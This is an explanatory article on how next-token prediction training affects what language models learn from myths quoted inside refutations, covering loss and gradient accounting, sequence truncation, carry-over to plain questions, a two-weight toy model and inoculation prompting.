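# How next-token prediction trains language models on myths quoted inside refutations

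## What does a model see when it trains on a refuted myth?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which get most of their knowledge from training on huge collections of writing. Those collections contain many false claims, some written by people who believe them and others by people trying to refute them, since it is hard to debunk a myth in writing without stating it. Training pushes the model to predict every word of a debunking article, including the myth itself. Working out what the model retains from this takes both mathematics and experiments.

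A *myth*, throughout, means a false claim that a text states in order to refute it. The *refuting frame* is the wording around the myth that marks it as false, such as a label, a warning, a verdict or a correction. One short text will serve as the example:

> People use only ten percent of their brains. This is a myth. Scans show activity throughout the brain.

The science behind the correction is settled. In *It's a myth that we only use 10% of our brains*, a fact-check by the American news service VERIFY, the neuroscientist Eric Chudler explains that brain images show activity in every part of the brain.

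The example is *myth-first*: the myth comes before the correction. A *fact-first* version runs:

> Scans show activity throughout the brain. It is a myth that people use only ten percent of their brains.

This rewrite moves both the fact and the label "myth" ahead of the myth. A text can put one before the myth without the other. For example, VERIFY's headline puts the label before the claim, but the fact appears only in the line below.

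### Tokens, loss and gradient

Before training, software splits the text into *tokens*, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. If each word and full stop counts as one token, the myth-first example has 21 tokens.

The model's job is to give a probability to each token in turn, given the tokens before it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole text:

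p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. It involves no approximation and holds for any sequence. At each position the model spreads its probability over the entire vocabulary, and training compares that spread with the token that actually came next. The *next-token loss* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens:

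L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a training text begins "People use only ten", and the model assigns "ten" a probability of 0.01 after "People use only". That token adds about 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). It would add about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and nothing at a probability of 1.

A model's output depends on its *weights*, which number in the billions. For each batch of text, the training software works out the *gradient*, the direction and size of the change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step that way. (In mathematics, the gradient points the opposite way, toward the steepest increase.) The same weights produce the prediction after "People use only" in a refutation, in an advertisement and in a student's question, so a step taken to fit one text can change what the model does with another. *Carry-over* here means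 how much a change learned in one context alters the model's answers elsewhere.

Nearly all large language models use *attention*, an operation that lets the computation at one position use information from other positions. In models that generate text, attention is *causal*, so each position can use only information from itself and earlier positions. Without that restriction, the model could copy the next token from the text instead of predicting it. In the myth-first example, the only text the model can use to predict "ten" is "People use only", because "This is a myth" comes later. In the fact-first version, the scans and the label come before "ten", so the prediction can draw on both.

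The restriction applies to the predictions, not to all of the learning. When the model predicts "myth", it draws on what it computed at earlier positions, including those in the myth sentence. The loss on "myth" therefore helps shape those earlier computations, and training can build an internal representation of the myth sentence that makes a denial easier to predict. Working out how the effects of the loss on the myth's tokens and on the denial's tokens combine takes a separate calculation.

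The first and longest stage of training is *pretraining*, which starts from random weights and runs over trillions of tokens. *Finetuning* trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of texts. These may be whole documents, with the same loss as above, or conversations, with the loss computed only on the assistant's replies. Chatbot developers usually add reinforcement learning, which scores complete responses, so a chatbot's answer about brains reflects more than next-token prediction.

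The effect of a refutation is easier to isolate in finetuning than in pretraining. In pretraining, any one article about the ten-percent myth is among many others on the same subject. The blog post *Reviving the 10% Brain Myth* (2010) noted that every relevant result on the first page of a Google search for "10% brain" treated the claim as a myth. This was only one search, and an old one, but it suggests that a model that denies the claim today could have learned to do so from any number of pages. The myth is therefore a poor test of what a model learns from a particular refutation, though it illustrates the problem well. In a finetuning experiment, researchers can invent a claim that no model has been trained on and write every text about it themselves.

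### How fact-checkers lay out a myth

Real fact-checks run longer than three sentences, and the verdict can come long after the claim. Herrero-Diz, Varona-Aramburu and Pérez-Escolar (2024), in *Debunking News as a Journalistic Genre*, analysed 60 debunking articles from 2019 to 2023, half from PolitiFact in the United States and half from Maldita.es in Spain. The headline usually states the hoax with a negation before or after it. The first paragraph describes the hoax and its origin, the body presents the evidence, and the last paragraph delivers the verdict. This order and its variants were more common than the linguist George Lakoff's "truth sandwich", which states the truth, then the lie, then the truth again. An editor at the Italian site Pagella Politica told Herrero-Diz and colleagues that the sandwich was difficult to use in ordinary work, because the false claim has to appear near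 the top. The study is qualitative and covers only two outlets, so it can't show what share of refutations on the web put the myth first.

Many outlets use a fixed template that states the claim as a bare assertion. In the Associated Press's *NOT REAL NEWS* (2023), "CLAIM:" introduces a flat statement that airport workers will have to wear masks again by mid-September, and "THE FACTS:" introduces the denial. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani outlet, puts "Claim:" and "Fact:" in a single paragraph. The claim and verdict are further apart in The Journal's *Many of the claims made about Covid-19 in a leaflet*, an Irish fact-check whose items go from "Claim:" to "Evidence:" to "Verdict:". Its entry on the claim that 99.8% of patients recover from Covid-19 has more than twenty short paragraphs before the verdict, "UNPROVEN". The same page opens with a summary list that puts each verdict directly under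 its claim, so training on the page would include both arrangements.

PolitiFact mostly gives its verdicts in a section near the end, with a title like "Our ruling" or "Summing up", according to *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023). Machine-written fact-checks may put the verdict closer to the claim. The instructions to the article-writing model in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) call for the claim in the opening sentence and a verdict in the second or third, so the myth still comes first.

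In a checklist for fact-checkers, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recommends that a headline repeat the claim and give a clear verdict and an explanation, on the grounds that readers update their beliefs only if the correction connects to what they originally heard. The charity's article on the running example, *Explaining the "we only use 10% of our brains" myth*, opens with the myth in quotation marks and denies it in the next paragraph.

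A refutation also tends to repeat the myth. In a 2000 article on the American fact-checking site Snopes, Benjamin Radford calls the ten-percent claim an old myth in the first paragraph, then quotes five versions of it before the section on evidence. They come from a magazine advertisement, a television promotion, stage psychics, a self-help programme and the performer Uri Geller. Geller's version is several sentences long and includes a short argument.

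Radford's article is not unusual for the site. Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues (2019), in *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 6,422 Snopes fact-checks, each with the claim and verdict at the top and the explanation below. Crowd workers judged that 40.8% of the 16,509 passages the fact-checkers had quoted as evidence supported the claim under examination, 13.7% refuted it, and the rest did neither. Only about 12% of the claims were rated true or mostly true, far too few to explain the difference. Hanselowski and colleagues attribute much of it to the sources, noting that 30% of the collected documents were false news or satire. So the quoted material in a refutation can support the myth far more often than it refutes it, leaving the correction to the fact-checker's own prose and the verdict.

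That verdict can be lost when a dataset is built. Training corpora consist largely of plain text extracted from web pages. In the plain text of a listing that includes Health Feedback's *Altered video of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promotes unproven use* (2025), the heading "CLAIM" is followed by the assertion that apple cider vinegar cures diabetes, but the heading "VERDICT" is followed by nothing, probably because the site displays its ratings as images. The headline still calls the use unproven, so part of the refutation survives. Researchers also sometimes remove verdicts on purpose. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* notes that LIAR-PLUS, a dataset built from PolitiFact articles, leaves out sentences with verdict words, such as "this statement is false". Two cases are too few to show how common such losses are in pretraining data, but they are a reason to check what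 a refutation looks like after processing.

### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to whole claims. A person who posts that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the claim, while a person who repeats it in a reply to say that it is inaccurate mentions it.

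In the running example, the writer mentions the myth rather than asserting it. But the first sentence, taken alone, is indistinguishable from a sincere assertion because it has no quotation marks or phrase like "some people think". Gligorić and colleagues point out that such marks are often absent from informal writing online. In their 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words, about the length of a phrase like "plot to alter DNA".

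They also tested whether models could tell use from mention when given a complete text. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so this figure should not be applied to current ones. Training on a text that states the myth first also differs from classifying a finished text, because the model has to predict the myth sentence without the later words that would show whether the writer means it.

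The loss formula has no term for whether a writer is asserting a myth or only quoting it. The same tokens after the same context produce the same loss, whatever the writer intended. The distinction can therefore affect what a model learns only through the tokens around the myth.

### Four things a model might learn

People who worry that refutations teach myths can be worried about quite different results. The table lists four and gives a test for each, using the running example.

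| What the model learns | Test | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| To recite the myth inside refutations | Supply the start of a refutation: "It is a common myth that people use only" | High probability for "ten percent" |
| To give the myth as an answer | Ask: "How much of their brains do people use?" | "Ten percent", with no denial |
| To reason from the myth as true | Ask what usually happens to people who lose brain tissue in an accident | An answer that makes sense only if most of the brain is idle |
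| To reproduce the refutation whole | Supply "People use only" and let the model continue | The myth, then the denial and the correct fact |

Recitation is harmless in itself. A model has to learn the wording of a myth to write a fact-check about it. We would expect a model that has the facts right to assign a high probability to "ten percent" after "It is a common myth that", so the result shows only that the model has learned the wording.

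Giving the myth as an answer is the failure that matters most to ordinary users, and tests for it must be phrased carefully. A *plain question* asks about the subject with no refuting frame in the prompt. "How much of their brains do people use?" qualifies. "Is it true that people use only ten percent of their brains?" is a doubtful case, since it supplies the myth and sounds like a question whose answer is no. Model output is also partly random, so researchers need to either collect many samples with several phrasings or directly compare the probabilities of the myth and the correct answer.

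Radford's article contains an argument that can be used to test whether a model reasons from the myth. If nine-tenths of the brain did nothing, most brain injuries would be minor, but people with head trauma are often severely impaired. A model might answer "ten percent" when asked how much of the brain people use and still describe brain injuries correctly. It would then have learned a stock reply without its consequences. The term *implanted belief* is reserved for a claim that training has put into the model and that the model asserts, reasons from and defends when challenged.

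A model that reproduces a refutation word for word may only have memorized the tokens. Better evidence that it has learned the myth is false would be that it still denies the claim when given a paraphrase or asked a plain question. Cutting the output off after one sentence can also mislead the tester, because a refutation that states the myth first will then look like an endorsement.

These results can occur together. A model could recite the myth in refutations, deny it when someone quotes it and repeat it when someone asks the question directly. The tests also mean little without baselines, which are the model's responses to the same prompts before training and, ideally, those of a copy trained on texts that assert the myth outright. Comparing the trained model with its earlier version shows what effect the refutations had, while comparing it with the copy shows how much the refuting context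 reduced the effect of stating the myth.

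## Does the loss reward a myth that the next sentence denies?

The loss does reward the myth. Training on a refutation makes the myth's words more probable after the text that precedes them, and the denial does not cancel this. This result covers only that preceding text, not every situation in which the myth might come up.

The argument for expecting harm starts from the fact that later words don't affect a token's loss. The loss on "ten percent" in "People use only ten percent of their brains" is the same whether the next sentence is "This is a myth" or "Our course will unlock the rest". Training can lower that loss only by making "ten percent" more probable, so a refutation seems to teach the myth just as effectively as an advertisement does.

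The premises hold for ordinary next-token training. The conclusion needs more than they supply.

### The accounting, token by token

Suppose, for simplicity, that "ten percent" is a single token, and that training raises the probability the model gives it after "People use only" from 0.20 to 0.60. The loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 0.51 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). This reduction of 1.10 nats is the same whatever sentence follows.

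The loss also includes terms for the tokens in the denial. If the probability of "myth" after "This is a" rises from 0.05 to 0.50, the loss falls by another 2.30 nats. The two reductions add together, and no term in the loss makes one offset the other.

A model can't improve its prediction of the denial by predicting the myth badly, because the training software always supplies the real preceding text, whatever the model predicted. When the model predicts "myth", the words "ten percent" are in the context even if it had given them a probability of one in a million.

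The word "reward" can be taken literally. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites next-token training as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the token that actually came next gets a reward of 1/p, where p is its current probability, and every other token gets zero. The other tokens are not explicitly penalized, but they lose probability because all the probabilities must sum to 1. In the myth-first example, these tokens include the openings of true statements. The token after "People use" is "only", so "all" and "every" become less probable at that point. The correct fact is rewarded two sentences later, after "Scans show", which is a different context.

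*Fill-in-the-middle* training, a common method, is an exception. Software cuts a document into three parts and presents the beginning, then the end, then the middle. If "ten percent" falls in the middle part and "This is a myth" falls in the end part, the model receives the denial before it predicts the myth, so the loss rewards predicting the myth *given* the denial. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a rate of 0.1 for this rearrangement, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the method. At that rate, nine documents in ten stay in their normal order, and rearranging a refutation helps only if the cuts separate the myth from its denial in this way.

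### Why an obscure myth gets a larger push

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token k has a simple form, set out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026):

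∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − Qₖ

Here zₖ is the logit for token k, pₖ is the model's probability for that token and Qₖ is its target probability. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The derivative for the token that came next is therefore pₖ − 1. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − pₖ.

| Probability of the myth's token before training | Loss on the token (nats) | Upward push on its logit |
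|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model can easily predict a famous myth once the sentence has begun, so another refutation that quotes it pushes the model only slightly toward the myth's wording. The push is almost at full strength for an obscure or invented myth, and it is concentrated on the names and numbers that the model could not have guessed. It also shrinks as the model learns, so the hundredth refutation of a myth has less effect than the first.

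Low-probability tokens can have a large effect. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same 1 − p weight as a special case of a formula for a family of losses, then compares several of those losses in finetuning. One variant ignored every token the model gave a probability below 0.2. On mathematics, which the models already knew well, this raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.7 to 38.2. On puzzles of a kind missing from the pretraining data, the standard loss did better because the model needed to learn the improbable tokens. An invented myth resembles these puzzles because its improbable tokens carry all the new information.

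*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Sun and colleagues trained models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" in a passage that linked the colour with joy. The text was one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then measured how far the keyword's probability had risen after other prompts on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand. The less probable the keyword had been in its text before training, the more its probability rose after these other prompts. The rise was very small when the starting probability was above about 0.001.

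The 1 − p rule explains the direction of this result but not the threshold, because the first push is nearly the same at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.01. A less probable token may receive near-full pushes for more steps because its probability has to rise further. Sun and colleagues did not study refutations, and their result concerns the spread of single words, so it supports the contrast between obscure and famous myths only by analogy.

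How much a weight changes depends on the push on the logit, how strongly the weight affects that logit, and the optimizer. Adam, for example, rescales each weight's gradient before applying it. The figures in the table are exact for the logits, but they don't predict how a chatbot's answers will change.

### What the denial does to the myth

The loss on the denial does affect how the model processes the myth, because its gradient flows back through attention to the model's internal states at earlier positions, including the one at "brains", where the claim is complete.

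Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, showed how to split this influence from the rest. For the state at any chosen position and layer, the full gradient is exactly the sum of three parts:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

For the state at "brains", the direct part comes from the loss on the next token, the full stop. The pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens, including "myth", which are predicted using that state through attention. The shared part comes from every path that bypasses the state, and it still matters because the model uses the same weights at every position.

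The loss on "ten percent" is computed from the model's prediction after "People use only", and the later denial does not change that term in the total loss. The denial adds gradient that trains the model to represent the myth as something about to be denied. Because the weights are shared, this gradient may also raise or lower the probability of "ten percent". But the denial's loss does not depend on that probability, so training on the denial does not systematically lower it.

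Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that standard training entangles a model's ability to generate a text with its ability to understand it. They use loss masking, which removes the reward for predicting chosen tokens but still trains the model on the tokens that follow.

How much models prepare for later tokens is an empirical question. A model's internal states often contain information about words still to come, and Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help later. To tell the two apart, they trained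 "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position sends no gradient to the states at earlier positions.

The myopic models failed almost completely on a synthetic task designed to require preparation. The difference was small on ordinary text with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture. The loss per token was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens. The gap grew with model size in tests of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

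Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. The two studies used different data, models and methods. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that convert earlier states into a form attention can read. Rofin and colleagues blocked that path too, which may explain part of the larger gap. In Gemma 2, a larger pretrained model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones, which favours breadcrumbs.

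Newer models prepare somewhat for later words, mostly at short range. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, internal features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article and helped it choose "an" over "a". In cases that called for "an", suppressing such features made the right article less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. When completing rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. Such interventions are stronger evidence of planning than decoding a later word from a model's states, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use, as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also stresses.

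None of these experiments involved refutations, and a model may not need to prepare for a denial. By the time it has to predict "myth", it can attend to the whole claim and work out then that the claim is false. The mathematics allows two outcomes, which could affect how the model answers a user who plainly asks how much of the brain people use. Training on refutations might build a check that runs only after words like "This is a", in which case the question might never trigger it. Or training might mark the claim as false wherever the model represents it, which could also help with the question.

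### The reward is for a context, not for a belief

The loss in the running example rewards a higher p("ten percent" | "People use only"). It contains no term for p("ten percent" | "How much of their brains do people use?"). Increasing the first probability need not increase the second.

As an idealized example, suppose that "ten percent" follows 60% of the occurrences of "People use only" in the training data. When the model gives "ten percent" a probability of 0.60, each occurrence followed by it pushes its logit up by 0.40, and each of the others pushes it down by 0.60. Averaged over all occurrences, the upward and downward pushes are both 0.24, so they cancel and the probability stays at 0.60. In general, the expected loss in a given context is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data for that context. The reward for the myth therefore drives its probability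 to 1 only if "ten percent" always follows.

The plain question is a separate context, with its own frequencies for what comes next. If 90% of the texts that contain the question answer it with "all of it", the best possible model gives that answer a probability of 0.90. Adding a million refutations that open with "People use only" would change the frequencies after those words but not after the question. With unlimited data and capacity, a model could reproduce the myth perfectly in refutations and never give it as an answer. If the frequencies differ between the two contexts and a real model still confuses them, the cause must be limited training and shared weights.

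This reply works only for contexts that occur in the training data. The loss doesn't constrain a model's predictions in any other context, so two models with the same perfect loss could answer a new question in opposite ways. This problem usually arises when researchers finetune a model on refutations of an invented claim. The documents never include a direct question about the claim, and adding more similar documents doesn't help.

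The other limit is that a refutation can put the plain question directly before the myth. A page might read, "How much of their brains do people use? Ten percent, according to a popular belief." The loss then rewards the myth as a continuation of the question, and the disclaimer doesn't change the loss on the myth's tokens because it comes after them.

Real models also fall well short of the ideal. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that training on next-word prediction affects how models perform unrelated tasks. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher, a task with one right answer however likely the message is. Its accuracy was 51% when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 is long out of date and the task was not about myths, but the result shows that text frequency can affect answers where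 an ideal model would ignore it. Only experiments can show how much the myths quoted in refutations carry over into answers to plain questions.

### When the cut falls between the myth and the denial

Refutations are often split across training sequences, though the discussion so far has assumed they stay whole. Models train on sequences of fixed length, usually made by joining all the documents end to end and splitting the result at regular intervals. A split can put the myth at the end of one sequence and the denial at the start of the next, and attention does not cross that boundary.

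When the myth comes first and a cut between training sequences separates it from its denial, the reward for predicting the myth is unchanged, because the denial never affected it. The cut does remove the gradient from the denial to the myth. The next sequence opens with "This is a myth", and the model learns to predict those words without seeing the claim. When the label comes first, the cut makes the model predict the myth without seeing the label.

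If cuts fall at random, the chance that one separates the myth from the verdict is roughly the number of tokens between them divided by the sequence length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) gives 8,192 tokens as the length that most pretraining still uses. At that length, the running example has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of losing its denial, because "myth" comes only five tokens after "brains". A fact-check whose verdict comes 1,000 tokens after the claim has about a 1 in 8 chance. The templates that put the verdict in the last paragraph are therefore the most likely to be split this way.

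Developers have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of language models, describes joining and splitting documents as the standard approach. The models' developers used it for pretraining and switched to a method that splits fewer documents only for a later stage on long texts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on sequences of 16,000 tokens, which halves the risk, and moving the cut points with each pass through the data, so a long refutation split in one pass may stay whole in another. DeepSeek-V4's developers pack documents to minimize cuts, although training starts with sequences of only about 4,000 tokens. No packing method can fit a whole document into a sequence shorter than it is. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists three options for such documents: splitting them, covering them with overlapping windows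 or dropping them.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves for a toy model that more data does not repair the damage from truncation. In its example, the first token of each sequence is a coin flip, and every later token repeats it with a fixed probability above one half. A model trained on sequences with the first token cut off predicts complete sequences less accurately than one trained on whole sequences, even with unlimited data. Likewise, an ideal model trained on refutations matches the frequencies in its training pieces, so if those pieces separate myths from their denials, its predictions will too.

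Ding and colleagues also trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, either splitting documents in the usual way or using *best-fit packing*, which fits whole documents together and cuts only those longer than the sequence. One test gave the models passages altered to contradict well-known facts and asked questions that required following the passage. With 2,048-token sequences, accuracy was 45.6% with the usual splitting and 51.0% with best-fit packing. Ding and colleagues did not test refutations, but the result is relevant because a model also has to give weight to the surrounding text to treat a quoted claim as false.

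Cleaning can also separate a myth from its denial, even in a short document. Freeburg notes that C4, an older and widely used collection of web text, includes only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark. This rule discards headings. It would delete a verdict such as "FALSE" on a line of its own, or VERIFY's headline calling the ten-percent claim a myth, while keeping any full sentence that stated the claim. Several later collections use other extraction tools, some of which keep section titles.

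Losing one refutation of the ten-percent myth hardly matters, since there are so many others. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that best-fit packing made little difference on most tests of common knowledge, and they argue that cuts do more harm to rare facts because fewer complete copies exist. The tokens of obscure myths also get the largest updates in training, and the web may hold only one or two refutations of such a myth, so a single cut between the claim and its denial could leave a model with only the claim.

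## How far does learning from a refutation spread to ordinary questions?

Training on a refutation can leave a model's answer to a plain question almost unchanged, or it can move the answer most of the way to the myth. The size of the shift depends mainly on how much the model uses the same weights in both contexts and how well it could already predict the myth's wording inside the refutation. Both effects follow from simple mathematics, but the most relevant experiments concern ordinary facts and trained behaviours, so some of the results apply to myths only by analogy.

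### From one context to another

Let c stand for the text before the myth in a refutation, q for a plain question on the same subject, and m for the myth's token (again counting "ten percent" as one). A training step on m in context c moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient of log p(m | c). The effect of that movement on the question is approximately

Δ log p(m | q) ≈ η ∇log p(m | q) · ∇log p(m | c)

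The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight adds to the total if changing it moves the myth's probability in the same direction in both contexts, and subtracts from the total if the directions are opposite. A weight that matters in only one context contributes nothing. Carry-over is therefore large when the model produces the myth in much the same way in both contexts.

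Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this kind of approximation to trace a prediction back to the training examples that affected it. The approximation ignores a remainder of order η², as *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, so it is accurate only for small steps. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives a version in log-probabilities and proves that the influence is symmetric. If a training step on the refutation raises the log-probability of the myth as an answer, a step on the myth as an answer raises the log-probability of the myth in the refutation by the same amount.

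The formula covers only the myth's token. The other tokens in the refutation contribute their own inner products, some of which may be negative. For example, learning to predict "activity throughout the brain" after "Scans show" could make "ten percent" a less likely answer to the question. Whether the refutation as a whole teaches or unteaches the myth depends on the sign of the sum over all the tokens, and the mathematics doesn't fix that sign.

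Adding up many steps is also risky, because the gradients change as the model learns. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed finetuning as an accumulation of such influences. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, they found that the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed in a toy model that influence can peak sharply and even change sign as a network moves between stages of learning. The formula is therefore probably a better guide to a short finetuning run than to all of pretraining.

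### A model with two weights

A toy model illustrates how the effects add up, though its numbers are not predictions about any real system. It has two possible answers, the myth and the fact, and two weights, a and b. The myth's logit is a in a plain question and a + b after a refuting frame, so a represents what the two contexts share and b represents what is specific to the frame. The myth's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

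If a starts at −2 and b at 0, the myth has a probability of 12% in both contexts. Training on refutations until its probability inside the frame reaches 95%, a logit of 2.94, raises the logit by 4.94. Both weights receive the same gradient, so each rises by 2.47 and a ends at 0.47. The myth's probability in the plain question is now 62%, although no training example contained the question.

Now suppose b starts at 4, so the frame already makes the myth's wording likely, with a probability of 88% before any training. The logit needs to rise by only 0.94. Half of that rise goes into a, so the plain-question probability increases from 12% to just 18%. The inner product for a single step, (1 − p(m | c)) × (1 − p(m | q)), is also smaller, starting at 0.10 here compared with 0.78 in the first case.

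| Starting b | Training data | Myth inside the frame | Myth in the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refutations only | 12% → 95% | 12% → 62% |
| 4 | Refutations only | 88% → 95% | 12% → 18% |
| 0 | Refutations and plain true statements, in equal numbers | 12% → 95% | 12% → 28% → 7% |

In the second row, the frame protects the plain question because it makes the myth predictable. Whether the frame also denies the myth makes no difference in this model. A headline that quotes the claim would make a later repetition predictable too, and so might the words "It is a myth that people use only" for a language model that has already learned the famous claim. But a bare label such as "false claim" hardly helps a language model predict the name or number in an invented claim, so b stays near 0 and the first row applies.

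The third row adds plain true statements, such as "People use all of their brains", which train the fact without a frame. At the start, each of these pushes a down by 0.12, while each refutation pushes it up by 0.88, so a still rises. The downward push then grows and the upward push shrinks, until they balance when the myth's probability in the plain question is about 28%. After that, a falls and b takes over predicting the myth inside the frame. By the time the myth reaches 95% inside the frame, its probability in the plain question is about 7%, lower than at the start. Adding the plain statements more than triples the number of refutations needed to reach that 95%.

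Adding the true statements afterwards works less well. It can return a to −2, which restores the 12%, but it leaves b at 2.47, so the myth still has a probability of 62% inside the frame.

All these figures depend on both weights learning equally fast. If b learned nine times as fast as a, the 62% in the first row would be 18%. If only a learned, it would be 95%. The order of myth and frame also matters, because b affects the prediction of the myth only if the frame is already in the context.

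### Facts learned in one wording and requested in another

A model trained on an ordinary fact can recall it almost every time with one prompt and never with another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" about invented countries. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never produced the capital after "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training made no difference.

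A second copy had already trained on other capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogues but not the list form used in the test. After the same training on the new facts, it answered correctly in the list form 97.7% of the time. The earlier examples helped a good deal even when their answers were wrong, which suggests that they taught the model how to respond to a type of request. A chatbot has trained on a huge number of questions and answers, so it probably resembles the second copy. If so, it could repeat a myth in reply to a plain question after training on that myth only as a statement.

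Jang and colleagues also found that the last few words of the prompt mattered most. In the copy trained only on statements, replacing the colon at the end of the list form with "is" raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%. Putting 30 tokens of unrelated text in front of the prompt didn't change which forms worked. This gives some reason to doubt that a warning at the top of an article confines what a model learns further down. But the experiment used irrelevant text, and only at test time, so it doesn't settle what a relevant warning would do during training.

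For the last layer of a model, which turns an internal state into logits, the inner product in the formula is the product of two numbers. One measures how similar the prediction errors are in the two contexts, and the other measures how similar the internal states are. Jang and colleagues compared these states just before the answer and found that the statement form and the list form produced more similar states in the copy with the varied earlier training. They then trained a model on plain statements while shifting its internal state toward the one that a different form would produce. Accuracy on a form that had previously failed rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, with no shift at test time. So with the same training sentences, carry-over depended on the model's internal state when it learned the fact.

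Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, provide a factual counterpart to the case where b = 4. They wrote 75 invented news items, with questions whose answers depended on them, and finetuned Qwen 2.5 models in several ways. The best method was to have the model write its own questions and answers about each item and then train on those. But when they put the news at the start of each training conversation, the benefit almost disappeared at every model size they tried. Their explanation is that a model with the news in its context can already predict the answers, so it has little left to learn. They call this *contextual shadowing*.

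When a refutation repeats its myth, the first full statement of the myth should likewise account for most of the push toward it. Shadowing could also weaken the correction if a summary at the top has already given the fact that the body explains.

### The theory of inoculation prompting

The closest large body of experiments is about bad behaviour. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers add an instruction to the training data that asks for an unwanted behaviour the data already contains, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. They hope the model will show less of the behaviour than if it had trained on the same data without the instruction. Two groups introduced the method in 2025, in papers with the same main title.

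Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a short theory of why it works. T(M, C) is the degree to which a model M shows some trait in a context C. M₀ is the model before finetuning and Mₛ is the model after finetuning with the inoculation prompt s. C₀ is the neutral context, without the prompt, and Cₛ is the context with it. T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward, and the theory assumes that training reaches this level in whatever context it uses. The change in the neutral context is then

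T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k × (T* − T(M₀, Cₛ))

The bracket on the right is how much the trait still has to change when the prompt is present. The factor k is the share of that change that carries over to the neutral context. If the prompt already brings out the full trait, the bracket is zero and training adds nothing in either context.

The two-weight model is a special case in which T is the myth's logit and the refuting frame is the prompt. Half of every change goes into a, so k is one half, and the two rows for refutations alone follow from the equation. Wichers and colleagues point out that k depends on the scale used for T, so a value for one kind of measurement can't simply be applied to another.

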